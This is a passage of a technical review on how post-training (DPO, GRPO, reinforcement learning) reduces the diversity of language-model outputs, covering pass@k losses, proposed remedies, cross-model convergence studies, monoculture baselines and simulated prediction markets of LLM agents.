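Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data affect how much diversity is lost, whereas earlier work tended to blame a particular algorithm. They point out that the same algorithm, DPO, removed 4% of the base model's diversity from the Think line and 23% from the Instruct line. Think had less diversity left by then, but DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about a tenth compared with more than a third for Instruct.

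They attribute this to Think's two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which come from related lines of training and probably answer in similar ways. A model that imitates them learns a narrow range of answers, so Think had little variety left for DPO to remove. Instruct had learned from more sources and still had some. If several developers use the same teachers, their models could also become more like each other.

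The supervised stage of Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and reduced that loss to 38%. More training on broader data therefore restored roughly two-fifths of the lost diversity. This suggests that the loss is partly reversible, although the recovered answers may not be the ones that disappeared.

These results don't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two lines also differ in their DPO data and in whether the examples contain reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, lists 150,000 preference pairs for the Think model of this size and 260,000 for Instruct. The two lines finished at nearly the same level, so broader data may delay the loss without preventing it. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers but acknowledge this limit.

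The same three researchers had compared methods and data more directly in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, then used embedding distance to measure how varied its summaries of news articles were. With Reddit data alone, the distance depended heavily on the method. It was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.35 after GRPO, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. When the models had supervised training on the news articles, the distance was 0.30 or 0.31 for every method. With pseudo-labelled data, it was 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning or DPO but 0.25 after GRPO. The choice of data can evidently nearly erase the differences between methods or enlarge them, at least for this model and task.

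The loss is also hard to attribute to one training stage. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested the previous generation, OLMo-2-7B, after preregistering its predictions. It based its measure of diversity on how predictable each new response becomes to a language model that has read the earlier ones. Diversity fell at every stage after the base model (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR) on both sets of prompts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) studied story writing and found that the stage with the largest effect depends on the training recipe and the size of the model. It also found a smaller loss with iterative DPO, which keeps collecting preferences on the model's latest outputs. This may be because those outputs expose the model to answers that a fixed set of preference pairs leaves out.

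The same stage can have opposite effects on different tasks. On GSM8K, DPO increased Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base model's level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models' answers are uniform only because the models reason before answering, and that reasoning leads to similar answers on every attempt. When they made the models skip their reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, but on most tasks the answers became little or no more varied. They conclude that the loss of diversity is in the weights and that switching off the reasoning cannot undo it.

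That conclusion is too strong for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's distance on summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the summaries also got much worse. A judge model chose them over reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so much of the extra variety may have come from summaries being bad in different ways.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer right answers

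On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the embedding distance among all answers with the distance among correct answers. The table shows both distances for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall in distance among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers. IFEval tests whether a response follows checkable formatting instructions, and MBPP is another set of programming problems.

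| | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On IFEval, nearly all the loss of diversity is real narrowing. Many different texts can satisfy the same formatting rules, and the trained model writes fewer of them. On HumanEval, nearly all the loss comes from removing programs that didn't work. Mathematics falls between the two, with more narrowing than one might expect for problems with only one answer. Correct solutions all reach the same final answer, so the narrowing is in how the model presents them.

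Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares of real narrowing, of 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval. Their figure for MBPP is 38%, which is hard to reconcile with the distances above. The final Think model's distances also imply a share of about 65%. Their comparison of program structure supports the higher figure, since variety among correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

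The HumanEval result also calls for some caution. Measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two of them, and the base model solved only 14% of HumanEval problems at least once in sixteen attempts. The base model's diversity figure is therefore based on a few problems, probably easy ones with little room for variety. If it had solved more, the narrowing might have looked larger.

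The narrowing also makes majority voting less useful. On GSM8K, voting over sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Most of that difference arises because Think has little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that are both right about 49% of the time on algebra, one trained by reinforcement learning alone and the other a Think model without its reasoning. The first had twice as much diversity among its correct answers, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the second.

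Many experiments on consensus training start from models that have already been through several stages of post-training. These models may produce weaker pseudo-labels than an equally accurate model with more varied answers. They may also lose little more diversity during the experiment, because most of it was gone before the experiment began.

### Stories and contested questions

The losses were large on questions where a single perspective could do harm. Think and Instruct each lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. Think lost slightly more, 80%, on one-sentence summaries of news articles, where few readers would miss the variety, so the PRISM figure does not necessarily mean that three-quarters of the viewpoints disappeared.

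Karouzos and colleagues warn against this reading. Embedding distance can measure whether answers became more similar, but not which opinions went missing. Suppose people ask whether voting should be compulsory. One model argues for it half the time and against it the other half. A second gives both arguments in every answer. The second scores much lower on diversity, yet each person who asks it learns more about the disagreement. A third model that always argues for compulsory voting would also score low, but it is the only one of the three that has lost a viewpoint.

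They tried to measure content more directly with a classifier that judges whether one answer contradicts or supports another. A score above 1 means contradictions outweigh support. On PRISM the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. So Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they supported each other, despite their similar meaning overall. The score can't distinguish a range of opinions from plain inconsistency.

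TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, allows a firmer judgement because its questions have right answers. Think lost 79% of the base model's diversity there. Its accuracy was also lower, at 8.6% compared with 10.0%, when it should have been higher if training had mostly removed misconceptions. The share of questions answered correctly at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. Majority voting reduced both models' accuracy, to 8.6% for the base model and 6.9% for Think. On these questions, training removed right answers, and misconceptions remained in the majority.

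Stories show the opposite pattern, with much less variety but clearly better quality. The Vendi score of sixteen stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for both Think and Instruct, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero models kept all of the variety and won about half of the comparisons. But the judge compared only one pair of stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise a model for repeating a story.

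### Why reasoning training can lower pass@k

In reasoning training, a loss of diversity usually shows up in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k is large, this value depends strongly on p for problems where p is small, and hardly at all for the rest.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average accuracy is 15.5%, and its pass@256 is 96%, because it has a 92% chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training then raises its success rate on the easier problem to 90% and lowers its rate on the harder one to 0.05%. Average accuracy nearly triples, to 45%. But the model now has only a 12% chance of solving the harder problem in 256 attempts, so pass@256 falls to 56%.

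In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Suqin Yuan and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and an answer key. The table gives pass@k in percent.

| k | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base model | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500, after GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
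| AIME 2025, base model | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, after GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |

The trained model wins if one can only afford a few attempts, and the base model wins with many. The lines cross later on AIME because its problems are harder, so it takes more attempts before the base model's rare successes add up. (The final gap on AIME is only two problems out of 30.)

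Whether pass@k falls depends on the model. Li and colleagues also used GRPO to train two models on math problems with known correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B's pass@64 on the 2023 AMC problems fell from 95% to 80%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@64 on the same problems rose from 87.5% to 97.5%, and its average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.4% to 67.7%.

The loss for Llama is about as large as the 13-point fall in pass@16 that Yan and colleagues measured on AMC after TTRL. The models, training problems and numbers of attempts differ, so subtracting one loss from the other wouldn't be valid. But the Llama result shows that a fall of that size can happen even when every training label is correct.

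### Too much practice on solved problems

Suqin Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to overtraining. Their training program sampled eight answers to each problem. If one of the eight is right, the natural estimate of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further practice on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't add to the set of problems the model can solve in 256 attempts. It can shrink that set by concentrating probability on a few approaches that don't work on other problems.

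Most updates are of this kind, and their share grows during training. Problems that the model got right in at least seven of eight attempts made up 16% of the training weight at the start and 64% after twenty passes through the data. From the fifth pass on, the success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

To test the explanation, they trained separate versions of the model, each updated only on problems it solved a particular number of times in eight attempts. The version trained on problems with no successes finished with a higher pass@256 than the base model on the difficult benchmarks. Versions trained on problems solved more often could fall below the base model, and the decline grew with the number of successes. This is good evidence that the choice of problems matters and that reinforcement learning doesn't have to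 reduce pass@k.

A model can improve by training only on problems it fails. Every sampled answer to these problems gets a negative reward, which lowers that answer's probability and shifts some probability to answers the model has not tried. The model could also solve many of these problems with more attempts, since eight attempts often miss a right answer that 256 would almost certainly find.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues also argue that ordinary training teaches new abilities, and that losses elsewhere hide them. On three benchmarks with 976 problems in total, the base model failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved 38 of these at least once, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. A single success in 256 attempts may be luck, so they also counted the clearer cases, in which the model that solved the problem did so at least five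 times. The evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for new abilities, because these cases include 32 of the 152 losses but only 3 of the 38 gains.

Their proposed remedy weights each problem according to how much training on it could still improve pass@k. In their main setting, about two-thirds of the weight goes to problems with no successes in eight attempts, and problems with four or more successes get none. The remedy also reduces the weight of positive rewards. Pass@256 ended at or above the base model's level on all four benchmarks, and on OlympiadBench it matched the base model at 78.5%. The tradeoff was lower single-attempt accuracy, which reached 37.1% on OlympiadBench, compared with 39.6% with GRPO.

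Stopping training early also helped. With a related method, pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 77.4% after five passes through the data and 73.7% after twenty, though single-attempt accuracy was about two points lower with the earlier stop. These results come from single training runs of one model, so small differences mean little.

Consensus training could adopt early stopping directly, but not the weighting. When a majority vote sets the label, at least one sampled answer always matches it, so no problem appears unsolved. The hardest problems, where the votes are spread across many answers and the most common one is most likely to be wrong, would look like problems the model had solved a few times.

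### When one method takes over

Pass@k can fall while single-attempt accuracy stays high, but Huang and colleagues describe runs in which accuracy itself eventually fell. Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO and several variants improved for a long time and then abruptly got worse. A KL penalty did not reliably prevent this.

They attribute the breakdown to the loss of alternative methods. As their theorem on concentration predicts, nearly all the probability gradually shifts to one strategy. A second theorem, which assumes that different questions mostly have different answers, gives the minimum number of usable strategies needed for a given level of accuracy. If training leaves fewer, accuracy has to fall. When they prompted the models to use particular methods, they found that distinct methods had become harder to elicit.

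They also derive a warning signal from the sampled responses. For each response i, let v_i be the direction in which the model's output scores would have to change to make that response more likely. The signal is

|Σ v_i|² ÷ Σ |v_i|².

The signal is 1 if the directions are unrelated and equals the number of responses if they are all identical. In a GRPO run, it passed the alarm level of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy dropped. It requires no answer key, which would make it convenient for consensus training. But a model that starts repeating itself for another reason could presumably trigger it too, so the signal alone doesn't show that lost methods caused the breakdown.

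Huang and colleagues propose a remedy, Mesh Learning, that tries to keep the model using several methods to solve problems. Before training, a larger model writes four short hints for each problem, each suggesting a different method. The model being trained attempts the problem with each hint, and a penalty slows the growth of methods whose probability is rising faster than the others'. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME problems with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% with the best ordinary training method.

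GRPO with the hints but without the balancing penalty stayed at 43.3%, so exposure to several methods was not enough to produce the gain, even though the hints bring in knowledge from a stronger model. Mesh Learning's advantage was even larger with more attempts. Its pass@128 was 32.6 points higher than that of the other training methods on the same problems, which suggests that it did more than make one favoured method reliable.

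### Penalties that preserve alternatives

A more common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the losses and gains from an ordinary KL penalty. The table shows single-attempt accuracy followed by pass@k, both averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, where k is 256 for the three smaller benchmarks and 16 for the two larger ones.

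| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.4, 71.9 | 27.7, 77.0 | 18.8, 55.1 |
| GRPO | 42.7, 70.6 | 48.7, 76.6 | 25.1, 43.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.8, 72.9 | 44.5, 75.1 | 22.0, 47.0 |
| Anchored method | 43.6, 73.4 | 50.7, 78.1 | 25.5, 47.1 |

The penalty lowered single-attempt accuracy by three to five points for every model. It raised pass@k for two of them but lowered it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it isn't a reliable way to get more varied answers. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty is too indiscriminate because it resists every change from the starting model, including changes that make a right answer more likely.

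They focus instead on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the next token has three candidates with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first turns out to be wrong. Lowering its probability raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, so the second gains four times as much as the third. Each correction therefore widens the gap between the likely alternative and the unlikely one, even if both are valid. To counter this, whenever an answer fails, their anchored method adds a pull towards the original model's eight most likely tokens, excluding the wrong one.

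The anchored method gave the best averages on both measures for all three models, except for the Llama base model's pass@k, where it recovered only about 3 of the 11 points lost with GRPO. In consensus training, the same pull would act whenever an answer disagreed with the vote. This might preserve a correct minority answer when the vote is wrong, but it would also preserve alternatives when the vote is right.

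Li and colleagues instead change the kind of divergence. They have the model rehearse the starting model's answers to questions the starting model already handled well, using either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries on the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird, on another query dataset called Spider, and on mathematics. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks.

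| | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL with rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS with rehearsal | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the ordinary reverse penalty preserved about as much as the alternatives. The methods differed on tasks outside the training data, most of all on mathematics, where the reverse penalty did worse than no penalty and the rehearsing methods lost almost nothing. So the rehearsing methods seem to work largely by keeping the model from forgetting other skills.

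How much diversity these methods preserve depends on how much the model rehearses. When Li and colleagues used every training question for both rehearsal and practice, pass@16 reached 76.6% on Bird, above the base model, and 90.3% on Spider. Accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO. The method needs an answer key because the model rehearses only answers known to be right. Consensus training would have to choose answers by vote, so the model would rehearse its most consistent mistakes along with its reliable answers.

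## Why separately trained models already give similar answers

Models can give similar answers without consensus training. If someone asks chatbots from twenty developers to name a tree, nearly all of them will say oak, although nobody rewarded them for matching each other. Similar answers therefore don't prove that consensus training caused the similarity.

### Open-ended requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real users, such as requests for ideas or creative writing, and sorted them into 6 categories and 17 subcategories. They then tested models on 100 of these queries, collecting 50 answers per query from each model.

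They measured similarity as one minus the embedding distance, so a score of 1 means that two answers have the same meaning. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The averages between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They also pooled the answers from 25 models to each query and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would have come from one model.

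These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same query would normally be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated queries, which is about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to one question will be more similar than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using answers from 43 of the original models and only pairs that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them were above 0.8.

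So a similarity of 0.75 may mean only that both answers are about time. Some real likeness remains, because 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured under one sampling method were above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs expressing different ideas. The 50 most similar answers came from eight models, but about 22 would be expected if the models were indistinguishable, so the models evidently keep some habits of their own.

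The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Answers from 25 models formed two visible clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Among the answers from the 43 original models, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. This refutes the description of two clusters, but it makes the models look more alike on this request. The example still favours Jiang and colleagues, because time was among the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

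Jiang and colleagues also compared human judgments of answers with scores from models. They gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs. The scores came from six reward models, four judge models and 56 language models, with each language model's score being the probability it assigned to the answer. All three kinds of score matched human judgments less closely when people rated the answers about equally, and when people disagreed with one another.

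Part of that drop is unavoidable, because answers with nearly equal average ratings leave little difference for a score to predict. But it still matters for training, because if people like two answers equally and a reward model scores one of them higher, training will favour that one. Developers who use similar reward models could then all train their models to favour the same answer.

### Name a tree

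Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked models for a single word and counted exact matches, which avoided the problems of embeddings. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 prompts. The October version covers 96 categories and 105 models from more than twenty developers, and each model answered each prompt up to eight times.

Oak made up 95% of all the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer took at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer took 58%. When Parikh asked the models simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The one-word limit doesn't explain this, since oak also led 95% of the replies when Parikh removed it. (Names are an exception. Asked for a painter in one word, the models mostly say Picasso, but with no limit their most common answer is Vincent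 van Gogh.)

People's answers are much less uniform than the models'. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with surveys in which US undergraduates listed examples, counting only each student's first. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, only 31% of students listed oak first. The comparison is imperfect because the students wrote long lists in about 2004, and each model contributed several answers. But when Parikh gave each model a single vote, on the 14 categories with full data, the gap was at least as large, at 75% against 34%. The uniformity therefore comes mostly from different models giving the same answer, rather than from each model repeating itself.

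Models that avoid the most popular answer tend to choose the same alternatives. Among the answers for a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. When asked for an unusual fruit, the earlier group of 44 models answered durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that asking for original metaphors made the most common idea less dominant, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

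It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models by release date and measured the embedding distance between answers from different developers' models. When the task was to list unusual uses for an everyday object, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Patel and colleagues didn't control for length, and long lists of uses for a shoe may have similar embeddings even when the uses differ. In Parikh's data, later releases gave more conventional answers in four of six major model lines, but he found no clear overall trend when he compared models of similar size.

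### What base models already prefer

Some developers publish their models' weights after each stage of training, so Parikh could see when the common answers appear. The table shows what percentage of the time each version gave the most popular answer among the 105 models.

| | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23 | 54 | 58 | 57 |
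| OLMo 3 7B | 25 | 37 | 43 | 42 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 | 22 | 19 | 18 |

Supervised fine-tuning is the largest step in all three. It was also where Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models lost most of their within-model diversity. But base models only continue text, so part of this step is learning to answer a question. Parikh therefore also measured the probabilities that base models assign to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already gave the most popular answer the highest probability in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but gave the top answer a larger share of the probability. The test was limited because it included only answers that were already popular with other models.

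In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) make the stronger claim that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining but doesn't introduce them. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still developed a favourite comparison for every topic except hope.

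The effect of adding one metaphor for each topic to the training data depended on how often the model already made that comparison. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common, the share stayed between 1% and 12%. The model didn't pick up metaphors about food, such as "time is a sandwich", at all, but repeating the sandwich metaphor five to seven times was enough to teach it. A phrase could easily occur five to seven times among the millions of examples in a real training set, so "not introduced" seems too strong.

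Finally, Fortier and colleagues tested three base models, which have had no fine-tuning. With a plain prompt, the metaphors varied. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, each model used certain metaphors clearly more often than others. The table shows each model's most common metaphor and its share of that model's answers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
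|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

This is good evidence that base models can repeat themselves, but weaker evidence that they agree with each other. The most common comparison is the same in all three models for only two of the five topics. When the topic is time, two answers from Llama use the same comparison in at least 76% of pairs, but an answer from Llama and one from OLMo match in at most 24%. Yet the chat models mostly compare time to a river. Pretraining may narrow the choice to a few likely comparisons without determining which one chat models will share, but the prompts and models in these experiments differ too much to be sure.

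### Weighing the causes

The best-supported reason why certain answers are popular is that developers train on overlapping collections of web text. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the pattern. Parikh calculated that if models chose among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would make up 12% of responses on average, but it actually makes up 63%. When models were asked for a vegetable, 92% of the answers were "carrot" and under 1% were "potato", even though "potato" is the more common word. Models probably learn something closer to which word usually appears in a particular context.

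But shared text can't explain how consistently a model gives the popular answer. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, yet V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and V3.2 in only 7. On average, V3.2's answers were about a third as common among other models as V3-0324's were. Most of that gap disappeared at temperature zero, so the later training mainly changed how widely the model samples.

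Another possible cause is training on text written by other models. A model that imitates another's answers picks up its favourites, which would explain why models from different developers answer alike. OLMo 3.1 32B provides a hint of this. The base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning the word was its most common answer, at 14%. Parikh searched the fine-tuning data and found the word in 395 of 2.15 million examples. In some of them, a made-up tool for generating random words returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is only a correlation, and later training cut the word's share to 2%, so OLMo is a poor guide to how other chatbots came to favour it. Parikh proposes testing the explanation by removing those examples and training again, but hasn't done so.

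This cause is also hard to separate from shared web text, because a base model may already have learned from chatbots' writing on the web. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others to behave like a chatbot. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the trend they found could come from models learning from each other, from shared data or from common training methods.

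The evidence that similar preference data makes models answer alike is weaker, at least in open models. DPO moved the two OLMo models 4 and 6 points towards the popular answers, but moved Tülu away from them by 3 points. The reward-model results in *Artificial Hivemind* show how preference training could push different models in the same direction, but Jiang and colleagues didn't trace any particular answer to it, and they leave the causes of likeness to future work. Preference data may matter more in the most conventional models in the census, which are heavily post-trained assistants from major developers, but outsiders can't inspect the stages of their training to check.

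Output format also affects how varied the answers are. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated the earlier census but asked for each answer in JSON, a format that software uses to exchange data. The share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. XML, another data format, also made answers more conventional over the whole set of prompts. YAML and CSV had no clear effect, and square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that the cause is training on tool use, where models often write JSON and XML.

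Format mostly reinforces answers that were already common, since the top answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories. It can't be the original cause of the similarity, because the models already gave similar answers in plain chat. But changing the format or the reasoning setting between two tests could be mistaken for convergence. With reasoning switched on, 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers. An experiment on consensus training therefore needs to keep the format and reasoning setting the same throughout.

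The evidence fits an explanation in which pretraining makes a few answers likely, supervised fine-tuning makes models favor those answers more, and format and reasoning narrow the range further. Nobody has yet trained otherwise identical models on separate collections of text to see how similar their answers would still be.

### Is likeness a safety problem?

In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that AI safety research should treat the loss of diversity as a central concern in its own right, even if the common answers aren't wrong. Part of the argument is that a model that produces only typical answers will miss rare cases, which often matter most. For example, unusual situations decide whether a self-driving car is safe, and unusual ideas lead to discoveries.

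Rios-Sialer also argues that the losses fall hardest on minorities, whose experiences are already rare in training data. In a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku, requests for a love story about a nurse usually produced one about a woman in a relationship with a man. Over time, people who rely on such models might find it harder to imagine alternatives or make sense of their own lives. Rios-Sialer adds that the training meant to make models safe also makes them less varied, and that too little research has gone into avoiding this.

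The nurse experiment supports the point about stereotypes, but only for one model and one kind of story. The larger claim depends on how people use models. It does little harm if every chatbot names an oak, and people can still get different ideas from books and each other. The danger is greater if chatbots replace those sources, because a second chatbot will often give a similar answer.

### How much agreement is too much?

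For questions with right answers, some agreement is inevitable. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the questions. Researchers often treat any agreement above this level as evidence of monoculture. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that the formula ignores differences in difficulty.

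Suppose two models take a test with 80 easy questions, which both always get right, and 20 hard ones, on which each has an independent 50% chance of being right. Both models are 90% accurate, so the formula predicts that they will match on 82 questions. They will actually match on about 90, made up of all 80 easy questions and, on average, 10 of the hard ones. Both will be wrong on about 5 questions instead of the predicted 1, and their error correlation over the whole test is 0.44, even though neither model's result on any given question depends on the other's.

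Jo and colleagues reanalysed results from 72 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and from 451 mostly open models on about 12,000 harder ones. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed difficulty to vary between questions, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

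But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real monoculture. Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so if every model in the study shares a misconception, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement among them. The excess appeared only when they added other developers' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models tended to miss. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

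Jo and colleagues still think some monoculture remains, because the 451 models' strengths and weaknesses grouped by developer and model family rather than by subject. They recommend that researchers choose a varied set of models and questions, justify their baseline in advance and check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines. They say it's still unclear what baseline would suit free-form text. Parikh's comparison with students is one option, but that baseline depends on which people one asks.

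Testing the same models before and after consensus training avoids some of these choices, but researchers still have to allow for changes in accuracy. If training raises two models from 70% to 90% accuracy, the formula's expected agreement rises from 58% to 82%, even if their errors stay independent. To interpret a rise in agreement, researchers therefore need to compare the models' answers with those of models that reached the same accuracy by training separately, or with an answer key.

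## Forecasting agents that make the same mistakes

A prediction market lets people bet on whether an event will happen, and its price serves as the group's forecast. The price can be more accurate than most individual traders' forecasts if the traders make different mistakes, because their errors partly cancel out. AI agents have begun to trade in these markets. In September 2026, the investing app Public announced that its users could have agents bet on events through the exchange Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

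*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of model agents and measures how often the agents are wrong together. It also compares models before and after DPO.

### A market of ten agents

Each trial used 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Ten agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, started with $100 each and traded one after another for three rounds. On its turn, an agent saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the answer's price, it spent a share of its money equal to the difference.

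An automated market maker sold the shares. If traders have bought q₁ shares of one answer and q₂ of the other, the first answer's price is

e^(q₁/100) ÷ (e^(q₁/100) + e^(q₂/100)).

The market can correct an agent's mistake only if other agents don't share it. Suppose the first agent is 95% confident in a wrong answer priced at 0.50. It spends $45 and pushes the price up to 0.68. A second agent that makes the same mistake with the same confidence pushes it to 0.76. If the second agent is instead 95% confident in the right answer, its bet cuts the wrong answer's price to 0.36.

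The agents usually shared errors. Some markets included agents instructed to bet against the truth, and Begin and colleagues call the other agents honest. In these mixed markets, the errors of two honest agents had a correlation of 0.70. In markets with only honest agents, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.68.

The market of ten agents was about as accurate as a single agent working alone. It was right on 68.0% of questions in one set of all-honest runs and 70.4% in another, compared with 70.2% for the single agent. If ten voters were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Begin and colleagues say that the market did worse than one agent, but the gap between the 67.6% they cite and the single agent's score is within the margin of error. They also list 67.6% elsewhere as the score of a market with one saboteur.

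### The effective number of forecasters

If N forecasters' errors have the same variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, their average error has variance σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N, the same formula as for the averaged biases of Yuan and colleagues' models. For M independent forecasters, it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

M = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

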